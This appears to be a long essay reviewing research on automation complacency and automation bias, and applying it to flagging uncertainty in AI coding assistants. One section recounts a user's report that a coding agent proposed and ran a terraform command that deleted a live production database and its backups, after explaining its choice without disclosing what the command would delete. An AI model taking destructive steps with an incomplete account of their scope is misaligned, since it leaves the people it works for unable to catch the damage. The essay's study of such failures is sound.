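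Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel are the main critics who regard complacency as a folk model. Besides the circularity already described, Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that such ideas cannot be falsified and that people apply them far too widely. If a crew misses a signal, an investigator can call them complacent, and no further fact about the crew could prove the investigator wrong. Hindsight makes the label more tempting. Anyone who knows how the voyage ended will see "DR" as the most important thing on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge, but to the officers it was two small letters on one of many instruments, and they had seen the letters come and go harmlessly before.

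Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, the last of which underlies much research on complacency. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. If so, the reasoning is not circular, because an experimenter who records how often people look at an instrument can find that they looked too seldom even when nothing went wrong, or that they looked often enough and still missed a failure.

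The reply works for experiments, where someone has taken those measurements, but much less well for accident reports. Nobody recorded where the *Royal Majesty*'s officers were looking, and the main evidence that they monitored the receiver poorly is that they failed to see the letters. They may have looked at the display and taken in only the coordinates. The critics are also right that "complacency" would add little to the NTSB's account of the tiny letters, the unconnected alarm and the two estimates that could not disagree, all of which were fixable. But design doesn't explain everything, because the second officer ignored several warnings from others on the bridge.

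Accident reports are also weak evidence about warnings because investigators mostly study cases where a warning failed. Suppose 1,000 ships lose GPS reception in a year, and on 990 of them someone notices the letters within an hour. The other ten drift off course, and three run aground. Investigators would find that the crew missed the letters in every accident, even though crews noticed them on 99% of the ships. Investigators also have no comparable group of ships without the letters, so they cannot tell whether the display makes officers check their other instruments less. The seventeen flights in the BEA's report partly make up for the missing successes, but those crews had warnings too, so the flights cannot serve as the comparison group.

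### A deleted database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for people learning data engineering, describes a comparable software failure of his own. He was using Claude Code to move a small website to the cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it manages. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save a few dollars a month.

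The current record was missing after a change of computer, so Terraform created duplicate resources, and Grigorev asked the agent to remove them. The agent loaded an older record, which also covered the live course platform. It then proposed deleting everything in the record with a single Terraform command, saying this would be cleaner than removing the items one at a time. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent go ahead. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later.

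Grigorev had understood and overruled an early warning about the general arrangement. Later, the agent explained why it had chosen this method, but not what the command would delete. By his account, it did not point out at that moment that the record now included the live database. The explanation may even have made the dangerous step look more carefully considered than it was. Like the ship's officers, Grigorev could have checked other information, since Terraform can produce a plan listing what a command will delete before running it. He wrote afterwards that he had relied too much on the agent and would now review such plans and run destructive commands himself.

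## Experiments with pilots, controllers and process operators

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can put the same failure in front of many people and count how many notice it. Since the early 1990s they have done this with monitors that sometimes miss a malfunction and aids that sometimes give wrong advice.

### The engine-monitoring experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once, in four half-hour sessions. They kept a drifting target centered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and supervised the engine gauges. An automated monitor also watched the gauges and handled most malfunctions, but the person had to catch any it missed.

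The researchers varied the monitor's reliability. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions throughout for some people and 9 of every 16 throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups differed widely in how many of the monitor's misses they caught. People whose monitor stayed at one level caught 33% of them, while people whose monitor switched caught 82%.

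Other participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught almost every failure, whatever the monitor's reliability. So the gauges were not hard to read, and a steady monitor was not enough by itself to make people careless. Participants missed failures when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks.

The comparison between groups partly answers Moray's objection that the experiment had not shown people looking too seldom. Averaged together, the two steady monitors missed 4.5 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the changing monitor also missed an average of 4.5, so both groups had about the same reason to look. Person and monitor together dealt with about 13 of every 16 malfunctions when reliability was steady and about 15 when it changed. It is harder to say whether the extra looking was worth the effort, because that depends on how serious a missed malfunction is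 compared with a badly kept target.

A programmer who does nothing but review generated code may still be more likely to miss a fault than the people who only watched gauges, because the reusable password link looks like ordinary working code, whereas anyone can see that a needle is in the wrong place.

### Rare failures and more capable machines

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in which the automation failed only once, because no airline would install a monitor that misses one malfunction in eight. Fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten.

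*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) also used more realistic levels of reliability. People flew by hand while watching a simulated aviation display for failures, and in one of the two experiments the automation failed only once in three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and with highly reliable systems they got worse as they gained experience. They also did worse when the monitoring took more thought, and their performance on those tasks declined over time too. Bailey and Mark Scerbo published experiments of the same design in 2007. Reading code takes much more thought than reading a cockpit display, so these results are a worse sign for programmers than those of the original experiment.

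May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people caught more failures as the automation became less reliable. But even with poor automation, they caught fewer than people who did all the monitoring themselves.

People tend to respond worst the first time a machine fails, because they have no reason to expect it. This first-failure effect makes complacency hard to measure, because a machine can surprise each person only once, so an experiment with 40 people yields 40 useful observations. Suppose 20 programmers see flags and 20 do not, and each reviews one change that contains one unflagged defect. If 7 of the first group and 10 of the second find it, flags may have cut detection from 50% to 35%, or the difference may easily be chance. Planting ten defects per person gives more data, but someone who has just found three no longer trusts the code as much. Experiments with many planted errors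 therefore tend to understate how much people come to trust unflagged work.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that automation that took over more of the work helped people more when it was right and hurt them more when it failed. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares this to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder. People with more automation also knew less about what was going on, but this effect was weak, and Wickens warns that the correlation doesn't prove that knowing less caused the bad responses.

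He illustrates the pattern with an experiment on a simulated robot arm, of the sort astronauts use. Some people steered the arm entirely by hand, others steered it along an orange line that the computer drew, and others supervised an autopilot that followed the line. Everyone with automation had practiced for hours while it worked perfectly. On the seventh trial the computer had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the alarm for nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot had given the best results on earlier trials, but the people supervising it did worst on this one. Those who steered along the line themselves did only slightly worse than those who had no help.

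In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported no sign of this trade-off among licensed operators running a simulated nuclear power plant, so it may not carry over from laboratory tasks to trained people doing a whole job. If it does hold for code, a coding agent is like the autopilot, and a code completion tool is closer to the orange line. The agent should then save more work in routine use, but its rare mistakes should be harder to catch.

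### Where people look

Professionals also miss problems when an aid is available. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots and controllers would share more decisions. An aid pointed out conflicts, meaning airplanes on course to come too close to each other. The controllers performed better and with less effort while the aid worked, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

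Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements and found that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. The *Royal Majesty* report lacks this kind of evidence. The eye movements suggest that these controllers had relied on the aid instead of doing some of the checking themselves, as a programmer does when reading only the flagged lines.

In 1997, Duley and colleagues tried to solve this by laying the automated gauges over the tracking task that people steered by hand, where they were already looking. People still missed the failures. The gauges were almost certainly in view, so the trouble was that people were not taking them in. Similarly, a programmer will have an unflagged line of code just below a highlighted one on their screen, and perhaps in the center of their gaze, without thinking about it.

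### Wrong advice

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put professional flight crews in a simulator and gave them conflicting signs about which engine had a problem. Some crews had an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the airplane and recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Of these crews, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of the crews who used a paper checklist. The paper group shows how many crews would have made this error without the automated recommendation.

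Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots on omission and commission errors. The automation sometimes failed with no alert, for example by not changing heading, and the pilots missed 55% of these failures. It also indicated an engine fire while the engine's other instruments read normal, and every pilot shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire.

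Caution may explain why the pilots acted on one message, since a real fire is much worse than a needless shutdown. It is harder to explain as caution that 67% of them later remembered seeing supporting evidence that had not been there. Programmers may likewise sincerely remember checks they never made, so studies that ask them afterwards how carefully they checked may be unreliable.

Skitka's students had less reason to trust their aid. They knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right, and they could check it by glancing at another part of the same screen. In the experiment where they missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, it also gave six wrong instructions. Skitka reports that they followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or about 65%. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

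Students with far more preparation did better, though some were still fooled. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. The students first spent about four hours learning to run it and diagnose its faults by hand, and had to pass a test to continue. They then worked with an aid that named the cause of each fault and, once they agreed, carried out the repair. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed readings for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

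Of the 44 students who had seen only correct diagnoses, nine (20.4%) accepted the first wrong one. In earlier experiments with the same sort of task, by Bahner, Manzey and others, between 20% and 75% of people did so. Six of the 22 students who had seen five correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with three of the 22 who had seen twenty. If complacency grew steadily with good experience, the second group should have accepted it more often, but the numbers are too small to rule out such growth.

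The most useful part of the experiment is the record of clicks, which shows the readings each student opened. Eleven students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, including two who had met an earlier failure. Six of the eleven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three, for example, thought the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth understood the contradictory readings but accepted the diagnosis anyway and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

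A record of which files a programmer opened would have counted five of those eleven as careful reviewers.

The effect of an automation failure also depends on whether the machine gives a wrong answer or no answer. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people in a process-control simulation got used to a diagnostic aid that was always right. Then, without warning, the aid gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. People without a diagnosis took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more.

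I think a programmer who receives an unflagged error is closer to someone given a wrong diagnosis than to someone who merely gets no warning, which is the milder case. The assistant has supplied code that is complete but wrong, and the programmer has no sign that it has stopped helping.

### Stated trust and actual checking

How much people say they trust a machine is a poor guide to how much they check it, though asking them is much easier than recording what they do. According to slides from a 2021 presentation at the National Academies, the correlation between the two is usually positive but often low, and one should not be used as a stand-in for the other.

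The spacecraft experiment shows that trust can recover without a matching drop in checking. Some students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. Their trust fell sharply, then recovered slowly over the next twenty correct diagnoses. They still went on opening about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. A trust questionnaire at the end of the session would have suggested that the effect of the early failure had mostly worn off.

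In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka writes in her summary that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this doesn't fit the figures in her table. Students' agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility correlated more strongly with following wrong instructions, at 0.66. That fits the idea that people treat a machine as a colleague who shares the work. But the students answered after the task, and someone who had just followed the aid all session might well describe it that way.

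Bailey found that people who reported more trust monitored worse, so trust ratings may show which of two groups is more likely to be complacent. But they can't show whether flags have made a programmer stop reading unflagged code.

### Remedies other than flags

More practice does little to improve monitoring, and Bailey's results suggest that long experience with a reliable system makes it worse. Skitka tested several alternatives on 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each student or pair also received one of three kinds of training. The table shows how many of the aid's six wrong instructions each group followed.

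| What the training told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors, and they must check | 2.59 |

Only the training about over-reliance made a statistically reliable difference. A second crew member did not help, although the copilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have kept them from watching the screen. The "Verify" prompt did not help either. It came with every instruction, right or wrong, so students could not tell from it which ones to doubt. This result is therefore weak evidence against flags, which mark only some choices, and better evidence against standing notices that an AI can make mistakes.

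None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid had not announced them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version of the study. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The study's results are compatible with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained students followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

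Training helps with wrong instructions but not with missed events, probably because an instruction reminds people of what they learned and an unannounced event does not. The same problem applies to flagged code. Even a programmer who knows that the flags are incomplete gets a reminder to think only at the flagged choices, where it is least needed.

Experiencing a failure works better than being warned about one. Everyone in the spacecraft experiment had been told that the aid could be wrong, but 20.4% of the students who met their first wrong diagnosis at the end accepted it, compared with 4.5% of those who had already met one at the start. The difference is seven people, though Bahner and colleagues had also found that operators became less complacent after meeting failures in training. The equivalent for flags would be to let programmers discover early that the assistant had left a serious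 error unflagged. The experiment lasted at most two hours, so it cannot show whether the effect would last through months of good flags.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some of the airline pilots in their study that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Telling airline pilots that they are accountable may have little effect because they already answer for their mistakes. The same may be true of programmers whose names are on a code change.

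Varying the automation's reliability had the largest effect in the 1993 experiment, but no one would deliberately make an engine monitor less reliable. A more practical approach is to return the task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved monitoring, whether a model set the timing in advance or the timing depended on the person's performance. A programming team could similarly have people review some changes with the flags turned off.

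An assistant's reliability varies anyway, because it does better on routine code than on an unfamiliar library. Whether this keeps programmers alert probably depends on whether they notice it. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the engine-monitoring experiment in 2004 and again found that people monitored constant, highly reliable automation poorly. In a related experiment, they told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the circumstances, and participants caught more of its failures. This is similar to flagging, but it describes situations that call for care instead of marking single items, so it gives people less reason to assume that everything else is fine.

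Another approach is to make checking easier. Wickens describes work by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid advised them how to keep airplanes apart, and its advice was perfect until it sent one airplane into the path of another. The standard radar display showed traffic only from above, so it was hard to see whether a climb was safe. Half of the participants also had a side view showing altitudes. The first failure badly hurt the performance of those without the side view. It hurt the others much less, and they also did slightly better when the advice was right.

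The side view showed the same kind of information every time, so people could see the conflict for themselves without the aid detecting its own error. Flags depend on that detection, which is their major weakness. Terraform's list of what a command will delete would have let Grigorev see the problem in the same way. Such displays are harder to design for code in general, where the relevant fact might be anything from a missing expiry date to a wrong currency. People can also look straight at the decisive reading without taking it in, as the experiment with the spacecraft students showed.

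Alberdi and colleagues point out that organizations favor training and new procedures when people seem to rely too much on a machine, although these do not address all the causes. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend changing the aid itself so that it shows when it is less confident. The aid in their experiment gave its wrong diagnosis without showing lower confidence, so the experiment does not test whether their recommendation would work.

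## Experiments in which the machine showed its own confidence

Pilots have tried an aid that helped them deal with ice and showed when it was less sure of its advice. Ice can make either the wings or the tail of an airplane stall. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tail stall by pulling back and reducing the flaps. The wrong remedy makes things worse, so bad advice can be more dangerous than none.

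### Advice about ice

In a study published in 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder first tested an icing aid that gave no sign of its confidence. Nine pilots flew simulated approaches without an aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. The stall rate was 30% without the aid, about 18% when the aid was right and about 89% when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the pilots had not encountered that kind of icing before.

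These rates give a rough idea of how much a confidence display could help. An aid like this has to be right about 83% of the time just to match having no aid. If it is right 70% of the time, the expected stall rate is 39%. That rate would drop to 22% if pilots could recognize and ignore the wrong advice, and did as well in those cases as pilots without an aid.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All of them used the same aid, which was right 70% of the time. Half knew only this overall figure. The other half also saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence, covering the current approach and the previous four.

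Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that pilots without the graph made about twice as many errors and followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

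It is less clear that the graph would help with a confident mistake. McGuirl and Sarter defined confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", and an aid that fully met that definition would never be confident and wrong. Their result is therefore mainly evidence about advice that comes with a low reading. The extra reversals might also protect a pilot from a confident mistake, because the pilot can soon see that the remedy isn't working, but a programmer gets no such sign from code with a silent defect.

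The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session and was unrelated to the icing aid. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph had not used up extra attention. But as Price objects, the pilots with the graph could not have done worse than those without it, who all missed the failure, so the result cannot show whether the graph drew attention away from the panel.

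### Confidence that turns out to be misplaced

A confidence reading can be accurate on average and still mislead in a particular case. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) describes an experiment in which 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each. After each image disappeared, the student decided whether it had contained an enemy target. In some trials, an aid first showed its confidence that there had been a target, as a number and a colored bar. In others, it gave no advice. The readings were well calibrated, since a target was present in 75% of the trials with a 75% reading, and likewise for 50% and 25%.

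The table shows how often students reported a target when there was none.

| Aid's confidence in a target | False reports, clear images | False reports, blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 36% | 57% |
| 25% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 63% | 81% |

When the aid was fairly confident and wrong, students made many more false reports than without advice. Missing a real target after a low reading is closer to missing an unflagged error in code, because a low reading suggests there is nothing to find. Spain and Bliss's figures imply that, in clear images, students found about 81% of real targets when the reading was 75% but only about 59% when it was 25%.

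The students couldn't look at the image again after seeing the reading, so the reading must have changed how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target, not how carefully they looked. Alberdi and colleagues had suspected this effect in warning software.

The aid's reputation also mattered. The researchers told some students that it was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although it performed the same for both groups. With blurred images and a 50% reading, the first group made false reports 68% of the time and the second 58%. Programmers may similarly put more trust in unflagged code if the assistant comes from a company they admire.

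Price found no benefit from showing confidence. Participants chose among prescription drug plans with an aid that recommended one, and some of them also saw how confident the aid was. Price tried several kinds of display, including facial expressions, and sometimes deliberately made the confidence a poor guide to whether the recommendation was good. People who saw a display didn't trust the aid differently or choose better than people who didn't.

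Participants received feedback after every choice, so they may have learned how reliable the aid was and ignored the confidence it displayed. Price also suggests that comparing many plans already took all their attention, in which case another number only gave them more to think about. A confidence score beside every line of a long code change would probably have the same problem, but a flag could avoid it by showing the programmer where to start.

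### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed the likelihood alarm, which also indicates how probable a problem is. In their experiment, people tracked a target while watching a set of numbers for a signal, and likelihood alarms helped with both tasks. Later researchers have mostly used colors to show likelihood, such as yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one.

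People respond more selectively when an alarm grades its alerts by how likely they are to be right. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) describes an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey. People with an ordinary alarm, which was right 43% of the time, responded to about 70% of its alerts. Others had an alarm that gave the same alerts in two strengths. They responded to 99% of the strong alerts, which were right 88% of the time, but only 31% of the weak ones, which were right 29% of the time. They responded to fewer alerts overall but chose them better.

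In 2014 Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared an ordinary alarm with two graded alarms, one with two strengths and one with three. Their 44 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an automated system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After an alert they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they couldn't inspect it. Each alarm gave 68 alerts.

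Participants could only guess which alerts of the same strength were genuine, so the alarms' accuracy gives an estimate of how many mistakes the participants made. The last two columns of the table show these estimates.

| Type of alarm | Alerts that people acted on | Faults missed after an alert | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | 38 of 68 | 13 | 22 |
| Two strengths | 16 of 16 strong, 12 of 52 weak | 12 | 10 |
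| Three strengths | 16 of 16 strong, 12 of 18 medium, 1 of 34 weak | 9 | 9 |

The graded alarms reduced needless repairs, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, which are usually the more dangerous mistake. An alarm with three warning levels led to fewer wrong decisions overall than one with two.

About 18% of the 34 weakest alerts were genuine, so they covered about six faults, yet people acted on only one. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants treated yellow much like green, so the graded alarm worked like an ordinary one with a higher threshold. If a coding assistant marks some choices as "slightly uncertain" and others as "very uncertain", users may likewise treat the milder mark much like no mark at all.

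Participants were right to ignore the weak alerts under this experiment's rules. They lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more likely than not. A programmer who sees an 18% chance that strangers can get into customer accounts has a much better reason to look.

Grading also made little difference to how many supply orders the participants completed as their other task. Wiczorek and Manzey had found a benefit in their earlier experiment, perhaps because their participants responded to many more of the ordinary alarm's alerts, so grading saved them more effort. In a dissertation on cockpit traffic warnings, Colcombe found that frequent false alarms made people worse at tracking a target and at a memory task, and that graded warnings did not offset this.

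### Checking the underlying information

Unlike the people supervising the chemical plant, programmers can read the code before deciding. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that when people can check an unreliable alarm, they tend to do so rather than ignore it. This leaves less room for grading to help. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check the alarms but made checking harder. Graded alarms then did no better than ordinary ones.

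Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, recorded whether people checked after alarms and after silence. Their 72 students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits shown for one second. A cue then indicated whether the digit was there. Students gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and could give up two points to see the grid for another three seconds. The researchers told half the students they were screening for cancer and the other half they were sorting two kinds of tissue.

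The students checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. Those who believed they were screening for cancer checked more overall than those who believed they were sorting tissue, and the difference was largest when the cues gave many false alarms. With these cues, the cancer-screening students often checked both "target" and "no target" results, while the tissue-sorting students did the least checking in the experiment.

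So people don't automatically stop checking items that a machine has passed as clear, and they check more when the stakes seem high. But people in this experiment had unusually good reason to check, because at least one in five "no target" cues was wrong. In the earlier example of a coding assistant, only 3.6% of the unflagged choices were wrong. No group could take a second look without getting cues, so the experiment can't show whether the cues raised or lowered the amount of checking.

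### Marks on mammograms

The clearest test of shifted trust comes from breast-cancer screening. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 specialists decided whether to recall the patient in each of 60 cases, 30 of which had cancer. The specialists could see where the software had placed its marks. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers for which these marks were wrong or missing. The results surprised them, so they gave the same 60 cases to 19 other specialists without the software's output.

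Of the cancers that the software left unmarked, specialists using the software detected 21% and those without it detected 46%. Both groups examined the same unmarked cancers, so this difference cannot come from those cancers being harder to see. The specialists using the software also detected fewer cancers on average across the whole set.

If marks raise the detection of marked cancers by 10 percentage points and lower the detection of unmarked ones by 25, the software has to mark more than 71% of all cancers to increase the total number found. In this test set, its output was wrong for half of the cancers.

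The main weakness is that the researchers recruited the second group later instead of assigning everyone at random, so the second group may have been better at reading mammograms. The gap was largest where the software had failed, which is some evidence against this explanation, because better readers would presumably detect more of the marked cancers too. But skill may also matter most for subtle cancers, which software is more likely to miss, so the pattern doesn't rule the explanation out.

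The cases also differed from those in normal screening. Half of them had cancer, whereas *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a 2008 study of the size of such marks, puts the usual figure below 1%. This could bias the result in either direction. Specialists who expect more cancers may look harder, but may also rely less on the marks when they can see that the marks are often wrong.

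A larger study avoided comparing different groups by having the same 50 professionals read 180 cases with and without the software. The standard analysis found no overall effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalyzed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found gains and losses that partly offset each other. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised detection of 45 fairly easy cancers, most of which it had marked, by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points.

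The size of the loss is uncertain because this group has only six members and the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after seeing the data. The direction of the result is still worrying for software teams, which often rely on their best engineers to find subtle faults.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the same study by examining which features of each image the readers had reported. Readers were less likely to detect a cancerous feature that the software had not marked, and false marks made them more likely to classify a harmless feature as cancer. About 13.5% of the decisions to recall a patient with cancer were responses to something other than the cancer. An analysis that counted only recalled patients would have recorded these decisions as successes. The equivalent in code review would be a programmer who rejects a change because of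 a badly named variable and never sees the reusable password link.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In a 2003 study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists examined old mammograms that had been judged normal at screening, including 31 from women whose cancers were found before their next screening. With detection software, the share of readings in which the radiologists identified cancer rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the recall rate among healthy women also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

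We can't tell from this total what happened to unmarked cancers. The software had marked 10 of the 11 that the first screening should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that showed slight signs, where radiologists most needed help. Marking a cancer helps little if the radiologist would have found it anyway, as Strigini and colleagues' model implies.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that trials in ordinary clinics have a further difficulty, because nobody knows how many cancers the radiologists missed until some of them appear later. A software company that tries to measure the effect of flags on its own programmers has the same problem, because some defects go unnoticed.

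Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, presented the software's findings in a message beside the image instead of as marks on it, because marks attract attention and cover part of the tissue. They varied how certain the message sounded, and the wording affected how well people detected cancers.

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tests a system that shows any rating it has for a suspicious spot only after a reader clicks on it. Nine readers detected more cancerous masses with this system than without it. The system doesn't give readers a list of marks, so they have to search the image themselves. A coding assistant could similarly show its confidence in a choice only after the programmer selects the relevant line, but a programmer who never suspects the line won't see the warning.

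### Uncertainty displays in cars

Drivers supervising an automated car also have to keep deciding how much to watch the road. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulator. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself in snow, and the other did not. Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, but also spent more time looking away from the road.

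The researchers regarded this as a benefit, since the drivers could do other things without driving less safely. But the benefit depends on the display giving warning. If it shows high confidence when the car can't handle the situation, a driver who relies on it is more likely to be looking elsewhere. The faster takeovers therefore don't show that the display would make driving safer in such cases.

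In 2019 Alexander Kunze and colleagues used a stylized heartbeat and a number to show drivers an automated car's uncertainty while they worked on a visual search task. Eye tracking suggested that drivers adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty, and they took over more safely in critical situations. But the display increased their workload and made them worse at the search task. Keeping up with a coding assistant's changing confidence may likewise leave programmers less time to read the code.

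### Effects on flagged and unflagged cases

Experiments on AI advice often record what people think of the system but not what they do after it fails. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that few measured whether people relied on the system less after an error. In one that did, reliance fell less than stated trust did. The older experiments with confidence displays mostly recorded behavior, but they seldom compared people who had the display with people who didn't on errors that came without a warning.

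| Domain and study | What the display flagged | Effect on flagged cases | Effect on unflagged cases | Did the study measure unflagged cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing, McGuirl and Sarter | Advice with low confidence | Fewer stalls overall | Every pilot missed the equipment failure, with or without the display | Only in a task unrelated to the aid |
| Radar images, Spain and Bliss | Likely targets | More reports of targets, including false ones | Fewer false reports at 25% confidence than with no advice | Yes, with a no-advice comparison for false reports |
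| Drug plans, Price | Confidence in each recommendation | No difference in trust or performance | No separate result | No |
| Chemical plant, Wiczorek and colleagues | Likely faults, in up to three strengths | People acted on all strong alerts and almost no weak ones | No result for containers without an alert | No |
| Blurred digits, Wiczorek and Meyer | Likely targets | Less checking than for unflagged images | More checking than for flagged images | Yes, but with no group that lacked cues |
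| Mammograms, Alberdi and colleagues | Suspicious areas | Smaller difference between the groups | Detection of 21% with the software and 46% without | Yes, but in different groups of readers |
| Mammograms, Povyakalo and colleagues | Suspicious areas | Slight gain on easy cancers, which mostly had marks | Loss on the hardest cancers among the six best readers | Indirectly, through the difficulty of each cancer |
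| Driving, Helldin and colleagues | Low ability to drive in snow | Faster takeovers | More time looking away from the road overall | Only through where drivers looked |
| Driving, Kunze and colleagues | High uncertainty | Safer takeovers | Drivers adjusted their gaze to the level of uncertainty | Only through where drivers looked |

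## Experiments on how programmers check code that carries no flag

Flags can reduce the checking of unflagged code only if programmers were already checking it. Several research groups published experiments in 2026 on how well programmers catch errors in AI-generated work when nothing marks it as doubtful. In the two experiments that give a clear rate, programmers missed at least half of the errors and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

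### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. For each task, participants read a list of requirements and asked a coding agent to write one function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the function, they had to get it through a set of automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

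In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one that visibly failed them. The silent defects were small. In a billing task, the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), or 39% overall. The rate ranged from 8% for the timetable to 75% for billing, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The seven participants who rated themselves advanced resolved 57.1%, compared with 16.7% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

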